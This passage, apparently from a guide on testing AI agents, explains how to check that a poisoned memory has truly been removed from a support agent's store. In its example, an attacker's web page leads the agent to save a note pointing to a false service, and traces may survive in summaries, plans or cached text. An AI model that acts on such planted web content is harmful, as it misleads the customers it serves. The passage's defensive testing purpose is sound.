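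The tester should also inspect the store directly. Lin and colleagues point out that a lower retrieval rate doesn't prove a system has forgotten something, since the content may survive where an ordinary search misses it. Summaries, unfinished plans and cached text can all contain it. For the support agent, searching every file for the false service's address would find exact copies but miss a step that refers to the service by name or description. The company also has to block the attacker's page, or the agent may open it while handling the next ticket and write the note again.
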